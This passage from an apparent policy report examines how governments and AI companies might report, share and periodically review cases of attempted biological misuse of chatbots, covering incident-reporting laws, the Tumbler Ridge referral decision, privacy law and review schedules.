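Officials would learn a good deal from such reports about where safeguards fail, but much less about the people whom safeguards stop. This omission is serious for biosecurity because a refused user can move to another model. The bill would let Commerce add kinds of reportable events by regulation, so the department could later require reports of credible cases without a new law.

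A developer would have seven days to report after it knew, or reasonably believed, that a reportable event had occurred. Commerce would require faster reports of imminent or ongoing danger. Commerce would then have to inform ten congressional leaders and committee chairs, within 48 hours if the report involved such a danger and within 30 days otherwise. Reports would include any known or suspected "threat actor", so they could identify a user. Commerce could share reports with intelligence agencies and the police, but governments could not use them to regulate the company that filed them. Because each day of a continuing violation would count separately, a developer that reported 30 days late could face a fine of up to $60 million.

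The bill has made little visible progress. LegiScan's *Bill Texts* (2026) lists it as H.R. 9477, with one sponsor, and shows that it was referred to the House Committee on Energy and Commerce on 25 June 2026. It will lapse when the current Congress ends in early January 2027 unless both chambers pass it first.

The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), also introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives, is a broader bill for federal oversight. *Congress moves at tech pace*, an essay on the website LessWrong, reports that the bill sets a 72-hour deadline and defines four kinds of critical safety incident, three of which require no harm. Most of the kinds in the state laws do require harm. House Science Committee Republicans' *H.R. 9333, AI Flaw Reporting and Security Enhancement Act* describes a voluntary programme at NIST to collect reports of flaws in AI systems. The programme would suit a researcher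 who had found a way around a biology filter, but it is not designed for reports on users.

### Europe, Britain and China

Article 55 of the European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the AI Office, part of the European Commission, "without undue delay". A serious incident includes one that leads directly or indirectly to a single death or to serious harm to one person's health. Article 73 contains a separate reporting duty for high-risk AI systems, such as those used in hiring, and rarely applies to a general chatbot.

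Companies may sign the EU's code of practice to help show that they comply with the AI Act. Signatories must file an initial report within two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and 15 for other serious harm to health. Before releasing a covered model, they must also give the AI Office a report on its risks, including biological ones. These reports cover harm and capabilities, but neither has to include blocked attempts at misuse.

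A different European law comes closer. Article 18 of the Digital Services Act requires hosting services to inform the police or judicial authorities promptly if they learn of information that makes them suspect that a crime threatening someone's life or safety has happened or is likely to happen. A company that found the man with the laboratory in Lyon would probably have such a suspicion. It is less certain that a private chatbot conversation counts as hosted content. OpenAI and Anthropic publish transparency reports under the Act, which suggests they accept that it covers at least part of what they offer.

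Britain has no dedicated AI law. Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) reports that the prime minister, Andy Burnham, wants international principles before a British bill. An older law may still require a report. Under section 38B of the Terrorism Act 2000, anyone who knows or believes they have information that might materially help prevent an act of terrorism must tell the police as soon as they reasonably can, unless they have a reasonable excuse. Failing to do so is an offence with a maximum sentence of ten years in prison. Terrorism in British law requires a political, religious, racial or ideological cause, so the duty would not cover a plan to poison a relative for money.

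China has the clearest duty to report attempted misuse. Article 14 of its 2023 interim measures on generative AI requires providers that discover a user engaging in illegal activities through their service to warn, restrict or cut off the user, keep records and report to the authorities. The rule would cover the man with the laboratory if his activities were illegal. But it applies to any illegal activity, not only threats to life, and Chinese law also forbids a good deal of political speech.

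| Law or bill | Deadline | First recipient | Maximum fine | Does it cover the blocked attempt? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | 15 days; 24 hours if an incident poses imminent danger | Office of Emergency Services; police or another authority in an emergency | $1 million per violation | No |
| New York RAISE Act | 72 hours; 24 hours if an incident poses imminent danger | Office in the Department of Financial Services; police or another authority in an emergency | $1 million, then $3 million | No |
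| Illinois SB 315 | 72 hours; 24 hours if an incident poses imminent danger | State emergency agency and Attorney General; police or another authority in an emergency | $3 million | No |
| EU AI Act and code | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher | No |
| EU Digital Services Act, Article 18 | Promptly | Police or judicial authorities | 6% of worldwide turnover | Probably, if the Act covers the conversation |
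| China's interim measures, Article 14 | None fixed | Relevant authorities | Set by other laws | Yes, if the use is illegal |
| Proposed US AI Incident Reporting Act | 7 days; faster for imminent danger | Commerce Department | $2 million per violation per day | No, if the safeguards stopped it |

### Voluntary referral and the Tumbler Ridge shooting

Where no law applies, companies set their own threshold for calling the police. The best-documented decision concerns an 18-year-old who killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, a town in British Columbia, on 10 February 2026. According to CIPPIC, a Canadian clinic for internet policy and law, OpenAI's automated systems had flagged the shooter's conversations about gun violence in June 2025. OpenAI banned the account but did not tell the police until after the shooting.

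CP24's *ChatGPT account linked to BC mass shooter banned for violating policy* (2026) reports OpenAI's confirmation that staff discussed a referral to police and concluded that the conversations did not warrant one. Edelson's *Before Tumbler Ridge, Reporting Suggests OpenAI Made a Choice*, a law firm's critical account, cites the *Wall Street Journal* as reporting that about a dozen employees reviewed the activity, that some wanted to contact the Canadian police, and that the company's leaders decided against it. OpenAI's policy required "an imminent and credible risk of serious physical harm to others" for a referral.

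In a letter to Canada's AI minister on 26 February, OpenAI's vice president of global policy, O’Leary (2026), explained the decision not to refer the account. Reviewers had found no "credible and imminent planning" in June 2025. OpenAI had since made its criteria more flexible, so that it could refer someone who had not discussed the target, means and timing of an attack. Mental health and behavioural experts now helped with difficult cases. O’Leary wrote that the company would have referred the account under the new criteria.

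According to the letter, the work with experts took place several months earlier, so the change had apparently begun before the shooting. OpenAI's new commitments were direct contacts with Canadian police, better detection of banned users who return, and periodic reviews of the thresholds in its automated systems. OpenAI had learned of the perpetrator's second ChatGPT account only after the perpetrator's name became public.

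Tumbler Ridge is strong evidence that the old threshold could miss a killer, but much weaker evidence about where to set the new one, because OpenAI has not published how many similar accounts it banned without a referral or how many of their owners went on to hurt anyone. If it banned thousands of such accounts and only one owner hurt someone, a threshold low enough to catch that person might refer thousands of harmless people to the police.

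OpenAI made more than 200 law enforcement referrals in the third quarter of 2026, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Says It Made Over 200 Law Enforcement Referrals in Q3 2026* (2026). That would be about 800 a year if the quarter was typical. OpenAI did not break the figure down, so outsiders can't tell how many referrals concerned biology, which countries they went to or whether the police found a real threat.

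A requirement of imminent danger suits a shooting better than a biological attack. A gunman may act within hours, but OpenAI assumed in its analysis that a biological weapons project would take weeks or months of questions. By the time such an attack was imminent, the attacker would no longer need the chatbot. Even the revised criteria, as O'Leary describes them, are meant to identify a risk of imminent violence. A threshold for biology could instead be that the user appears to intend harm and has taken a practical step, such as renting a laboratory. This would cover the man in the invented case and exclude someone who asked an alarming question once and did nothing more.

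Canadian authorities have also had trouble obtaining information since the shooting. OpenAI contacted the police, but Weichel's *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter's chat history* (2026) reports that the company refused to give the conversations to the government of British Columbia, which sued it in California in September. The Canadian Press's *OpenAI challenging B.C. privacy order for details of Tumbler Ridge shooting* (2026) reports that OpenAI is challenging a separate order from the province's privacy commissioner to produce documents. A government that relies on companies' goodwill may therefore receive a company's account of events without the records needed to check it.

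### Limits under American law

The Stored Communications Act, a 1986 US federal law, generally forbids services that carry or store the public's electronic communications from disclosing their contents, including to the government. But a company may disclose them to a government agency if it believes in good faith that an emergency involving danger of death or serious injury requires disclosure without delay. It may also disclose them with a user's consent, or where necessary to protect its own rights or property.

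A company could easily use the emergency exception for a user who announced an attack for the next day. The man with the laboratory is a harder case, because he is dangerous but may be months from success. A cautious lawyer might advise the company to wait, which is another reason companies stress imminence in their thresholds. Congress could remove the doubt with a narrow exception for credible biological threats.

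The Act's coverage of chatbots is also unsettled. Congress wrote it with email and remote data processing in mind. Its protection for data that customers store with a processing service depends partly on whether the company is allowed to read that data for other purposes, such as improving its products. Many chatbot companies reserve that right, at least for some customers.

Police generally need a warrant to get the contents of an account, and a warrant requires probable cause to believe that they will find evidence of a crime. This works when they already have a suspect. To find one, police have occasionally used "reverse keyword" warrants, which make a search company identify everyone who searched for a particular phrase. In 2023 the Colorado Supreme Court allowed evidence from one of these warrants because the officers had acted in good faith, but it did not decide whether the warrant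 was valid. A similar warrant for a pathogen's name would mostly identify students and scientists.

The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution forbids unreasonable searches by the government but doesn't restrict private companies, so a company may scan conversations for its own reasons and pass on what it finds. But if the company acts as the government's agent, its search counts as a government search. In *Skinner v. Railway Labor Executives' Association* (1989), the Supreme Court considered rules that required railways to test workers for drugs after some accidents and permitted tests in other situations. It held that even the optional tests were government searches, because the government had strongly encouraged them and wanted to share the results.

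Congress has avoided this problem with child sexual abuse material. Companies must report the material they find, but the law explicitly does not require them to look for it. Courts have generally accepted that companies that scan anyway do so for their own purposes. A law on hazardous biology could likewise require reports of credible cases without requiring a filter. The drawback, which Stein and colleagues pointed out, is that companies would have a reason to find less.

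A law that ordered companies to scan every conversation would be riskier because a defendant could argue that the company had searched for the state without a warrant, and prosecutors might lose the evidence. The government would have a serious reply, since the Supreme Court upheld the railway tests as reasonable because they served safety and not ordinary criminal investigation. It is uncertain whether a court would accept that argument for millions of private conversations, particularly if police routinely received the results.

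When a company has a specialist read a conversation before referring it, investigators have a stronger legal basis for reading it without a warrant, and they receive fewer false alarms. In *United States v. Wilson* (2021), a federal appeals court held that police needed a warrant to open images that Google's software had flagged but no employee had viewed. Another appeals court had reached the opposite result on similar facts a year earlier.

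### European data protection

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation requires a legal basis for every disclosure of personal data. According to its preamble, a company has a legitimate interest in telling the authorities about possible crimes or threats to public security, so reporting one suspect and including the relevant messages will usually be lawful. Sending the authorities every biology flag would be much harder to justify, because nearly all the people reported would be innocent. The regulation also restricts private registers of criminal offences, which could affect a shared list of suspected users.

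Member states can pass laws that require more, but the EU's highest court has limited them. In *La Quadrature du Net* (2020), it ruled that a state could order telephone and internet companies to retain everyone's traffic data (records of who contacted whom and when) only while the state faced a serious threat to national security that was genuine and either present or foreseeable. The order had to be temporary and open to independent review. The contents of chatbot conversations reveal far more than traffic data, so a court would probably be at least as strict about them.

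### Which agency should receive what

No single agency can use all of this information. AI institutes such as CAISI understand the models and can test whether a safeguard has failed, but they have no power to search a house. Police have that power, but few officers could tell a worrying question about a virus from a routine one. In the United States, the FBI has a coordinator for weapons of mass destruction in each field office, and federal guidance already directs DNA suppliers to these coordinators when an order looks suspicious. AI companies could use the same contacts without waiting for a new institution.

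Intelligence agencies can better assess a case like the covert platform for virologists, because they may know what a foreign institute does besides its published research. Health and emergency agencies need to know whether someone may already have a particular agent, so that they can check supplies of treatments and tell hospitals which symptoms to look for. They rarely need the person's name.

The company could send the FBI the name of the man with the laboratory, his conversations and the evidence of the lease. CAISI would need only an account of what he tried and how the filter responded. Health officials would hear about the case only if investigators found signs that he had obtained the pathogen. Fewer officials would then learn his identity, which matters if he turns out to be harmless.

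The state laws do not divide reports like this. California and Illinois send them to emergency agencies, which can at least organise a response. New York sends them to its financial regulator, which has experience supervising large companies but no obvious expertise in biology. Under the New York State Senate's text, the regulator may pass reports to other agencies. In a biological emergency, companies' separate duty to alert a suitable authority within 24 hours would probably matter more.

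### Warning other companies and other countries

The company that bans the man may do the most good by warning its competitors. The Stored Communications Act is less strict here in that it lets one company give another account records, such as an email address, though not the contents of messages. The second company could then look for him among its own users.

The Frontier Model Forum's members agreed in 2025 to share information about threats, vulnerabilities and dangerous capabilities. Such an agreement can cover several of the largest American developers, but a person refused by all of them can still go to a company outside the Forum. Companies have had more legal support in cybersecurity, where a 2015 American law protected them from lawsuits when they shared technical signs of an attack under set conditions. A technical sign such as a malicious file need not identify an innocent person,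 but a warning about a suspicious biologist nearly always concerns someone who may be innocent.

Warning foreign governments is even harder. The emergency exception in the Stored Communications Act allows disclosure to a "governmental entity", which the Act defines as an American federal, state or local body. An American company may therefore have to go through American authorities or an international agreement to send a conversation to foreign police, even when hours may count. The direct contacts OpenAI has promised in Canada should help the two sides reach each other, but they do not change the law.

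On 9 November 2026, six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026) reports that the signatories promised to share alerts about serious incidents but set no deadlines. By comparison, the International Health Regulations give governments 24 hours to notify the World Health Organization once they judge that a disease event may be an international emergency. The signatories would also have to decide whether a failed attempt counts as a serious incident. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign, so the Paris Call would not oblige Google to warn anyone if the man with the laboratory turned next to its Gemini model.

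## How often should the findings be reviewed?

Findings should be reviewed on different schedules, depending on what officials might do about them. Police who learn that someone has rented a laboratory to grow a pathogen may need to act the same day. An analyst who wants to know whether such cases are becoming more common needs several months of figures. Officials considering a new rule for AI companies need longer still, because they have to find out what caused a change and whether it will last.

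### Hours for a person, months for a pattern

A credible case needs a first decision within hours, even though OpenAI expects a biological weapons project to take weeks or months of questions. Investigators seldom know how far a project had progressed before they noticed it, or what the person was doing away from the chatbot. Anthropic found that members of the group in northern Yemen were back on Claude within hours of test-firing a guided rocket, to work out why the test had failed. A company that checked on the group once a week might have learned of the test days late.

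At first, someone only has to save the conversations, judge whether the person may already have a dangerous agent, and choose who will investigate. The investigation may take months.

Investigators should also review open cases every week or so, because new facts can change how a case should be assessed. Anthropic saw a developer of electronic warfare software in China change the program's default scenario, midway through the project, to 12 targets in Taiwan. Similarly, in biology, a toxin researcher might start asking about releasing the toxin.

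Analysts looking for patterns can work more slowly, but how long they can wait depends on how long companies keep records. If a company kept conversations for only the 30 days that Anthropic requires for its most capable models, analysts doing a quarterly review could reread only the conversations from the last third of the quarter.

Policy should change more slowly because the evidence for it takes longer to collect. The largest laboratory trial of novices ran in the summer of 2025, and its results came out in 2026. A government that changed its rules every quarter would also struggle to tell whether any of them worked, because companies need time to comply and analysts then need several quarters of data to see an effect.

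### What the published proposals recommend

*Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* (O'Brien, Ee and colleagues, 2024) proposes a US government office that would collect reports of dangerous capabilities in AI models and pass them to the agencies able to respond. It calls for reporting deadlines and cites two from cybersecurity: 72 hours for operators of critical infrastructure and one hour for federal agencies. It does not set a deadline for AI. Its estimate of the office's workload assumes that leading developers would test their models roughly every quarter, but it does not recommend that interval.

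Several experts whom O'Brien and colleagues consulted thought the government should eventually monitor capabilities continuously. Small improvements can add up to a dangerous capability even if none is alarming on its own. *An Early Warning System for AI-Powered Threats to National Security* (Kraprayoon, O'Brien and Ee, 2024) recommended starting with a "fire alarm" for sudden jumps in capability and moving to continuous monitoring once there was more concrete evidence of major national security implications. It reported no immediate concern at the time. Anthropic has since judged that Claude Mythos Preview had probably crossed the company's lower threshold for biological weapons, which arguably meets the paper's condition for continuous monitoring.

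The Future of Life Institute came closest to recommending a timetable, in its comments on a 2024 US Commerce Department proposal for quarterly reports from developers of the most powerful models. It wanted each report to include an up-to-date account of the developer's safety practices, and it wanted developers to disclose unforeseen model behaviour within a week of discovering it rather than in the next quarterly report. In January 2025, President Trump revoked the executive order behind the proposal.

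Other proposals leave the interval open. Kolt and colleagues ask whether companies should report at a fixed number of days before or after a release, or when a model crosses a risk threshold, though a threshold may be harder to define. Stein and colleagues suggest regular streams of aggregate data, like those that payment companies send to Britain's national statistics office, but do not say how often. Hersman wants the proposed fusion centre to share threat information day to day but sets no date for an overall assessment.

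These proposals mostly concern when companies should report or how often someone should test the models. Nobody appears to have proposed how often a government should review what it learns about hazardous biological use of the models. Any schedule for these reviews has to be based on the purpose of each review and the number of cases.

### Why a month's count can mislead

Suppose that companies report four credible cases a month on average. Some months will bring two cases and others seven, even if nothing has changed. If the cases occur independently and at a steady average rate, the Poisson distribution gives the probability of each possible count:

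P(*k*) = *e*^(−λ) λ^*k* / *k*!

Here λ is the average, *k* is the count, *e* is about 2.718, and *k*! is the product of the whole numbers from 1 to *k*. With an average of four, exactly four cases will occur in about 20% of months. Eight or more will occur in 5.1% of months, and nine or more in 2.1%.

Officials need a rule for when a count is high enough to investigate. Any rule will sometimes produce a false alarm, because a count can be high by chance. Suppose officials want fewer than 5% of reviews to produce a false alarm. A threshold of eight cases would narrowly break that limit, so they set the threshold at nine.

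Now suppose the true rate doubles to eight a month. That is still below the alarm threshold of nine, which a month's count would reach only 41% of the time. Officials who looked at only one month would probably miss the doubling.

A quarterly count would work much better. The normal average would be 12, and the lowest alarm threshold that meets the 5% limit would be 19. If the rate doubled, the average would rise to 24, and the count would reach 19 about 87% of the time.

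A doubling in cases is easier to detect over a quarter than over a month because chance variation grows more slowly than the count. The typical variation is the square root of the average count, which is 2 for a month averaging four cases and about 3.5 for a quarter averaging 12. Doubling adds four cases to the month, or twice the typical variation, and 12 to the quarter, or about three and a half times the typical variation.

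| Period counted | Normal average | Alarm at | False alarm in one review | Doubling detected in one review | At least one false alarm in a year |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Week | 0.9 | 4 | 1.5% | 12% | 54% |
| Month | 4 | 9 | 2.1% | 41% | 23% |
| Quarter | 12 | 19 | 3.7% | 87% | 14% |

This comparison slightly understates the value of monthly reviews, because officials would hold three of them in a quarter. The chance that at least one detects the doubling is 79%, and it might detect it two months sooner than the quarterly review. The quarterly figure also assumes that the rate doubles on the first day of the quarter. If it doubles halfway through, the quarterly review has only a 44% chance of detecting it.

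A sensible compromise is to add up the latest three months at the end of every month. With the alarm set at 19, this total has a 26% chance of revealing the doubling after one month, 62% after two and 87% after three. The speed of detection no longer depends on when the quarter begins, but checking more often causes some additional false alarms.

Real case counts will vary more than the Poisson model assumes. The covert platform for virologists served dozens of scientists, so a company that uncovered a similar platform might add many cases in a day. A new filter could also suddenly double the count. Both would cause more false alarms than the table shows, so officials should respond to an alarm by asking the companies for an explanation before concluding that the threat has grown. Officials should review any credible case involving release without waiting for the count to reach nine.

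### Events that should bring a review forward

If reviews follow a fixed calendar, officials may not consider a new model until weeks after its release. Suppose a developer releases one model on 28 October and a stronger one on 18 November. At a quarterly review on 31 December, officials would consider the first model nine weeks after its release and the second six weeks after.

Scientists who summarise AI research for governments have had to abandon a yearly timetable. Yoshua Bengio, who chairs the International AI Safety Report, wrote in the foreword to its first update, *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025), that significant changes can happen within months and sometimes weeks. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) reports that the January 2025 edition needed updates in October and November, and that a full second edition followed in February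 2026.

Officials should hold an extra review after a major release, a serious safeguard failure, the release of a capable open-weight model, or an attack. They would need to define a major release strictly, or every small update could trigger a review. One option is to count only models that do clearly better on biology tests or have substantially different safeguards. A large change to an existing model's safeguards should count too, such as Anthropic's decision in August 2026 to let Fable 5 answer many more biology questions.

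Soon after a model is released, officials will learn more from reading cases than from counting them. In the earlier example, two weeks would normally bring two credible cases. If the rate doubled, a two-week count with the same 5% limit on false alarms would detect the increase only 21% of the time. But investigators who read the cases may notice within two weeks that users are getting a kind of help the previous model could not give.

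After a safeguard fails, officials need to know how many kinds of request can get through and whether anyone has used the weakness. A dispute in June 2026 showed the problem with having no agreed procedure. On 12 June, the US government forced Anthropic to withdraw Mythos and Fable 5. According to Hersman, Anthropic objected that the government had acted on a narrow way around the safeguards that did not work generally. The company restored access on 30 June, after reaching an agreement with the government. The concern was mainly about cyber attacks, but the same dispute could easily arise over a biology filter. Hersman calls the episode a "pickup game" in which both sides made up the rules as they played. If they had agreed beforehand on who would test the weakness and how severe it had to be to justify a withdrawal, they might have settled the matter in less than 18 days.

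The release of an open-weight model calls for a different kind of review because people who switch to it disappear from companies' figures. A fall in credible cases at the large companies in the following months would therefore not be reassuring. Officials would have to test the model themselves and watch for changes in refused DNA orders and police cases.

After an attack, investigators should find out within hours whether the suspect used a language model, so that the company that runs it can preserve the records and look for accomplices. Analysts should expect more flags whether or not there are accomplices, since many people will ask chatbots about the news.

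Extra reviews still depend on routine monitoring. Whittlestone and Clark accept that bringing experts together for a specific purpose can be the best way to learn about a field that has just changed rapidly. They add that unless governments already collect data continuously, they will often fail to notice what the experts should examine.

### Comparisons with disease and threat reporting

Public health agencies already report urgent cases faster than routine ones. In the United States, state health departments voluntarily send cases of many diseases to the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), which publishes weekly tables. Under an agreed protocol, the states telephone the CDC within four hours about a case of anthrax that may be deliberate, and within 24 hours about some other diseases. A biosecurity office could also separate urgent cases from routine counts.

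The weekly interval is harder to justify for language model use than for influenza. Influenza can spread widely in a week, and there are enough cases for a weekly count to be informative. Four credible cases of hazardous model use a month are too few for that. Investigators also have to judge whether a case is credible, whereas a laboratory test can confirm influenza. Someone planning an attack may change accounts or models to avoid detection, while patients do not usually try to avoid diagnosis.

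The International Health Regulations, the main treaty on the international spread of disease, set out when governments must notify the World Health Organization of an event within 24 hours. Officials ask whether the event is serious, whether it is unusual, whether it could spread across borders, and whether it could lead to restrictions on travel or trade. If the answer to at least two of these questions is yes, they must notify the organization. A short written test like this would help companies and police agree on which cases need action within hours.

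The comparison fails in two respects. The 24 hours start only after the government has assessed the event, so a slow assessment can delay the notice without missing the deadline. Similarly, a company could take weeks to decide that a case is credible. The regulations also cover outbreaks and other public health events, which usually leave physical evidence, but a credible case may consist of one person's private conversations. There is rarely a good reason to tell every country about that person.

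National biodefence assessments are a better model for reviewing policy. From 2006, the US Department of Homeland Security produced a bioterrorism risk assessment that was meant to appear every two years. It compared the risks from many biological agents to help officials decide where to spend money. Two years is a reasonable interval for decisions about vaccine stockpiles, which take years to build, but it is too long for AI. Anthropic's 2025 assurance about sophisticated users no longer held for its newer models by September 2026.

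*Department of Homeland Security Bioterrorism Risk Assessment* (2008), a US National Research Council report, advised the department to treat terrorists as intelligent adversaries who observe defences and adapt to them. The same applies to hazardous users of language models, some of whom return within days of a ban. An assessment based on last year's behaviour may describe methods they have already abandoned.

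### A possible schedule

The schedule below is a synthesis of these proposals and practices. No government has adopted it, and the exact intervals are matters of judgement.

| When | What to review | Who reviews it | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Within hours | Each new credible case | Company specialists, then police or an intelligence agency if they refer it | Whether to intervene, investigate or close the case |
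| Weekly | Open cases | The investigators responsible | Whether new facts make a case more or less urgent |
| Monthly | Credible cases over the latest three months; share of use that filters cannot check | Analysts in a government biosecurity office | Whether to ask companies to explain a change |
| Quarterly | Full returns from all large companies | The biosecurity office, with AI testers and intelligence and health officials | Whether safeguards, staffing or the indicators need to change |
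| Yearly | Trends, new evidence on uplift, results of police investigations | Senior officials and outside experts | Whether to change the law or reporting thresholds |
| Within a day of a serious safeguard failure or an attack | The failure or attack and any related accounts | The company, AI testers, and police or an intelligence agency | Whether to restrict a model or warn other companies |
| Two weeks after a major or open-weight release, and again after three months | Cases at first, then counts; outside sources for open-weight models | AI testers and the biosecurity office | Whether earlier conclusions still hold |

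There is a reasonable case for fewer reviews. In the Poisson example, officials who checked every week would have a 54% chance of at least one false alarm in a year, and any single check would detect a true doubling only 12% of the time. After repeated false alarms, police and ministers might start to ignore new ones. The schedule avoids some of this by having investigators discuss individual cases every week while analysts review the totals only at the end of the month.

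Workload is another reason not to review the findings too often. Kraprayoon and colleagues estimated that an office of 15 people could handle between 100 and 1,000 reports of dangerous capabilities a year. If a biosecurity office of the same size received returns from ten companies, it would have about 80 person-days for each quarterly return, but only about six for each weekly one. Companies would also have to prepare more returns, perhaps using the same specialists who investigate credible cases.

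Frequent reviews can also lead officials to act before they understand what has happened. In January 2026, a social network called Moltbook attracted wide attention because more than a million AI agents were apparently using it. Security researchers then revealed that humans had directed much of the activity. A government that assessed Moltbook in its first few days might have responded to something that was not happening. This risk is greatest after an attack, when ministers will be under pressure to announce something. They could make any emergency restriction expire after three months unless a fuller review supports keeping it.

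## Do the benefits of monitoring exceed its costs?

Even a modest schedule of reviews requires specialists, secure computers and work by AI companies, and it will put some innocent people under investigation. Whether monitoring is worthwhile depends on how much harm it prevents, which nobody has measured. The closest evidence comes from past biological attacks and from two older systems in which companies report their customers to the authorities. This evidence supports a small system for serious cases far better than one that lets officials read everyone's conversations.

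### How monitoring could prevent harm

The most obvious benefit of monitoring is that it can stop an attack. A company notices that a user seems to be preparing one and tells the police, who find the person before the attack is ready. This works only if the attacker uses a monitored model, the company recognises the danger, and the police act in time. Even then, the report adds little if the police were already watching the attacker.

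A government could also link one person's activity across companies. Suppose someone asks one chatbot about a pathogen, another about suppliers and a third about renting a laboratory. Each company sees a question that many harmless people ask, so none of them reports the user. An office that received records from all three might recognise a plan. But companies would then have to report people who fall below their usual threshold, which would put more innocent users in the office's files. The office would also need something that connects the three accounts, such as a shared phone number.

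American banks already link customers in this way, because the law lets registered banks share suspicions about money laundering and terrorism with one another. FinCEN's *Year in Review for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026), from the Treasury bureau that collects banks' reports, counts more than 65,000 suspicious activity reports that mentioned such sharing, about 1.4% of the total. Just over 80 of those 65,000 concerned terrorism. Sharing evidently works as a routine practice, but it produces few leads on a rare crime such as terrorism.

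Monitoring can also reveal which safeguards fail. If one company's filter lets a hazardous answer through, officials can check whether other companies' filters have the same weakness. A curious student's conversation can expose this gap even if officials never catch an attacker. They may also find that some safeguards are stricter than necessary. Walsh and Gronvall (2025), in *Virologist Opinions*, argue that judging a tool only by its theoretical potential for misuse may overstate the danger, and that data on how people use it may give a better estimate.

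Finally, monitoring may deter people. Someone who believes a hazardous question could reach the police may not ask it, and may give up or settle for a worse source of help. Deterrence is hard to measure because people who never ask leave no record. It is probably weaker for informed attackers, who can switch to an open-weight model, than for impulsive people.

### Would past attackers have left a trace?

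Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult that released nerve gas on the Tokyo subway in 1995, had earlier tried and failed to make biological weapons. *Revisiting Aum Shinrikyo* (Bleek) describes this effort as the most extensive biological weapons programme by a non-state group discovered so far. Much of what outsiders know about it comes from former members, and *Aum Shinrikyo* (Danzig, Sageman and colleagues, 2012) uses their accounts to reconstruct the cult's difficulties.

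There is a good case that a group like Aum would leave a trace today. Aum tried for years and failed repeatedly. The head of its programme had done doctoral work in virology but had little practical experience with bacteria. CNAS's *Cult Demonstrates Chemical Terrorism Threat* (2011) reports that Danzig, at the launch of the study, stressed that such work requires a hands-on feel for the laboratory. Scientists in that position would be tempted to ask a chatbot, perhaps for months, why their work kept failing.

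But Aum chose not to order bacteria from legitimate collections because it feared that investigators could trace the order, so it would probably have worried about a chatbot's records too. It also had millions of dollars to spend on its weapons, more than enough to run a private model.

Aum Shinrikyo's caution is also the best historical evidence that monitoring can deter attackers. The cult avoided legitimate strain collections and turned to other sources, and Bleek thinks it most plausibly failed because it never obtained a dangerous strain. Fear of leaving a record may therefore have protected people in Tokyo. But this is only one case, and Bleek lists many other mistakes that would probably have defeated the cult anyway. An attacker who avoids a monitored chatbot today also loses less than Aum did by avoiding the collections, because the alternatives are better.

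In 1993 neighbours complained about a foul smell from a cult building. Japanese police collected samples, but nobody tested them until after the subway attack. A report from a chatbot company might have been ignored too. It might also have given someone a reason to test the samples, since two weak warnings about the same group are more persuasive than one.

The anthrax letters of 2001, which killed five people and sickened 17 in the United States, are a much weaker case for monitoring. The Department of Justice's *Amerithrax Investigative Summary* (2010) concludes that Bruce Ivins, a scientist at an army research institute, acted alone in sending them. Ivins died by suicide in 2008 before prosecutors could charge him, so no court tested the evidence. A National Research Council panel found in 2011 that the scientific evidence alone could not establish where the anthrax came from.

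If the Department of Justice is right about Ivins, the anthrax attacker already had the material, the laboratory and the skill. He would have needed nothing from a chatbot, and any questions he asked about anthrax would have looked like part of his job. His employer might have got him an exemption from the filters. The department also describes emails in which Ivins wrote about his worsening mental health. He might have confided in a chatbot too, but a biology filter would not screen for such messages, and most people who write them are harmless.

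Chatbot records might have been more useful after the anthrax letters arrived. Investigators spent more than 600,000 hours over seven years and examined over 1,000 possible suspects. The records could have helped them check people's accounts of what they had been doing, but would also have contained alarming questions from many innocent anthrax researchers.

The most encouraging precedent for monitoring is from 2018, when German police arrested a man in Cologne who had made the toxin ricin at home and was planning an attack. A foreign intelligence service had noticed his online purchases and alerted the police. Someone like him might well consult a chatbot today, and the company that runs it could alert the police in a similar way.

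There are too few of these cases to estimate a detection rate, but the people who are easiest to catch seem the least able to cause a catastrophe, as with today's chatbot users.

### Banks' reports and the CyberTipline

American banks must tell the government about transactions they suspect involve crime. FinCEN received 4.8 million suspicious activity reports in fiscal year 2025, up from 4.3 million in 2022, and 464 agencies could search its database. The FBI arrested 5,957 people whose names were connected to banks' reports, and courts convicted 2,795. Those figures include people named only in automatic reports of cash transactions above $10,000. A connection also doesn't mean that a report started or helped solve the case.

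Of the investigations that the Internal Revenue Service's criminal investigators opened in 2025, 11.7% originated from a report by a bank or other filer, usually a suspicious activity report. But about 89% of their cases had at least one report on the main suspect. Investigators evidently use the database mainly to learn more about people they already know about. The same might be true of a biosecurity office, in which case the ability to check a name against past reports would matter more than the number of new names it received.

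Most individual reports seem to produce no result. The Bank Policy Institute's *Getting to Effectiveness*, a survey by a lobby group for large banks, found that participants reviewed about 16 million alerts in 2017 and filed over 640,000 suspicious activity reports. Among banks that kept track, law enforcement followed up on a median of 4% of reports. That figure probably understates how often reports are used, since the group wants lighter rules and the police can use a report without contacting the bank. Better figures are scarce because law enforcement agencies usually don't track whether the reports were useful, according to *Bank Secrecy Act* (2022), an audit by the Government Accountability Office. As a result, FinCEN can't tell banks what to improve.

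Automatic cash reports, which are triggered by the sum involved, are followed up even less often. Banks in the survey received enquiries about an average of 0.44% of them, and GAO found that law enforcement had opened only about 5.4% of those filed from 2014 to 2023. Reports written because a transaction looked suspicious were roughly nine times as likely to draw an enquiry, although this ratio is imprecise because it compares a median with an average. Raw biology flags resemble the automatic reports, while credible cases resemble the reports based on suspicion.

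American law requires online companies to report child sexual abuse material to the CyberTipline, which is run by the non-profit National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC). NCMEC passes the reports to the police. Its *2025 CyberTipline Report* records 21.3 million reports that year. Staff escalated more than 53,000 of them, or about one in 400, because they were urgent or a child was in imminent danger.

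Many of the other reports were of little use. More than 10% of companies' reports lacked the information needed to determine where the offence happened. Amazon's AI services sent over 1.1 million reports about suspected material in training data, but these contained nothing about an offender or victim that the police could act on.

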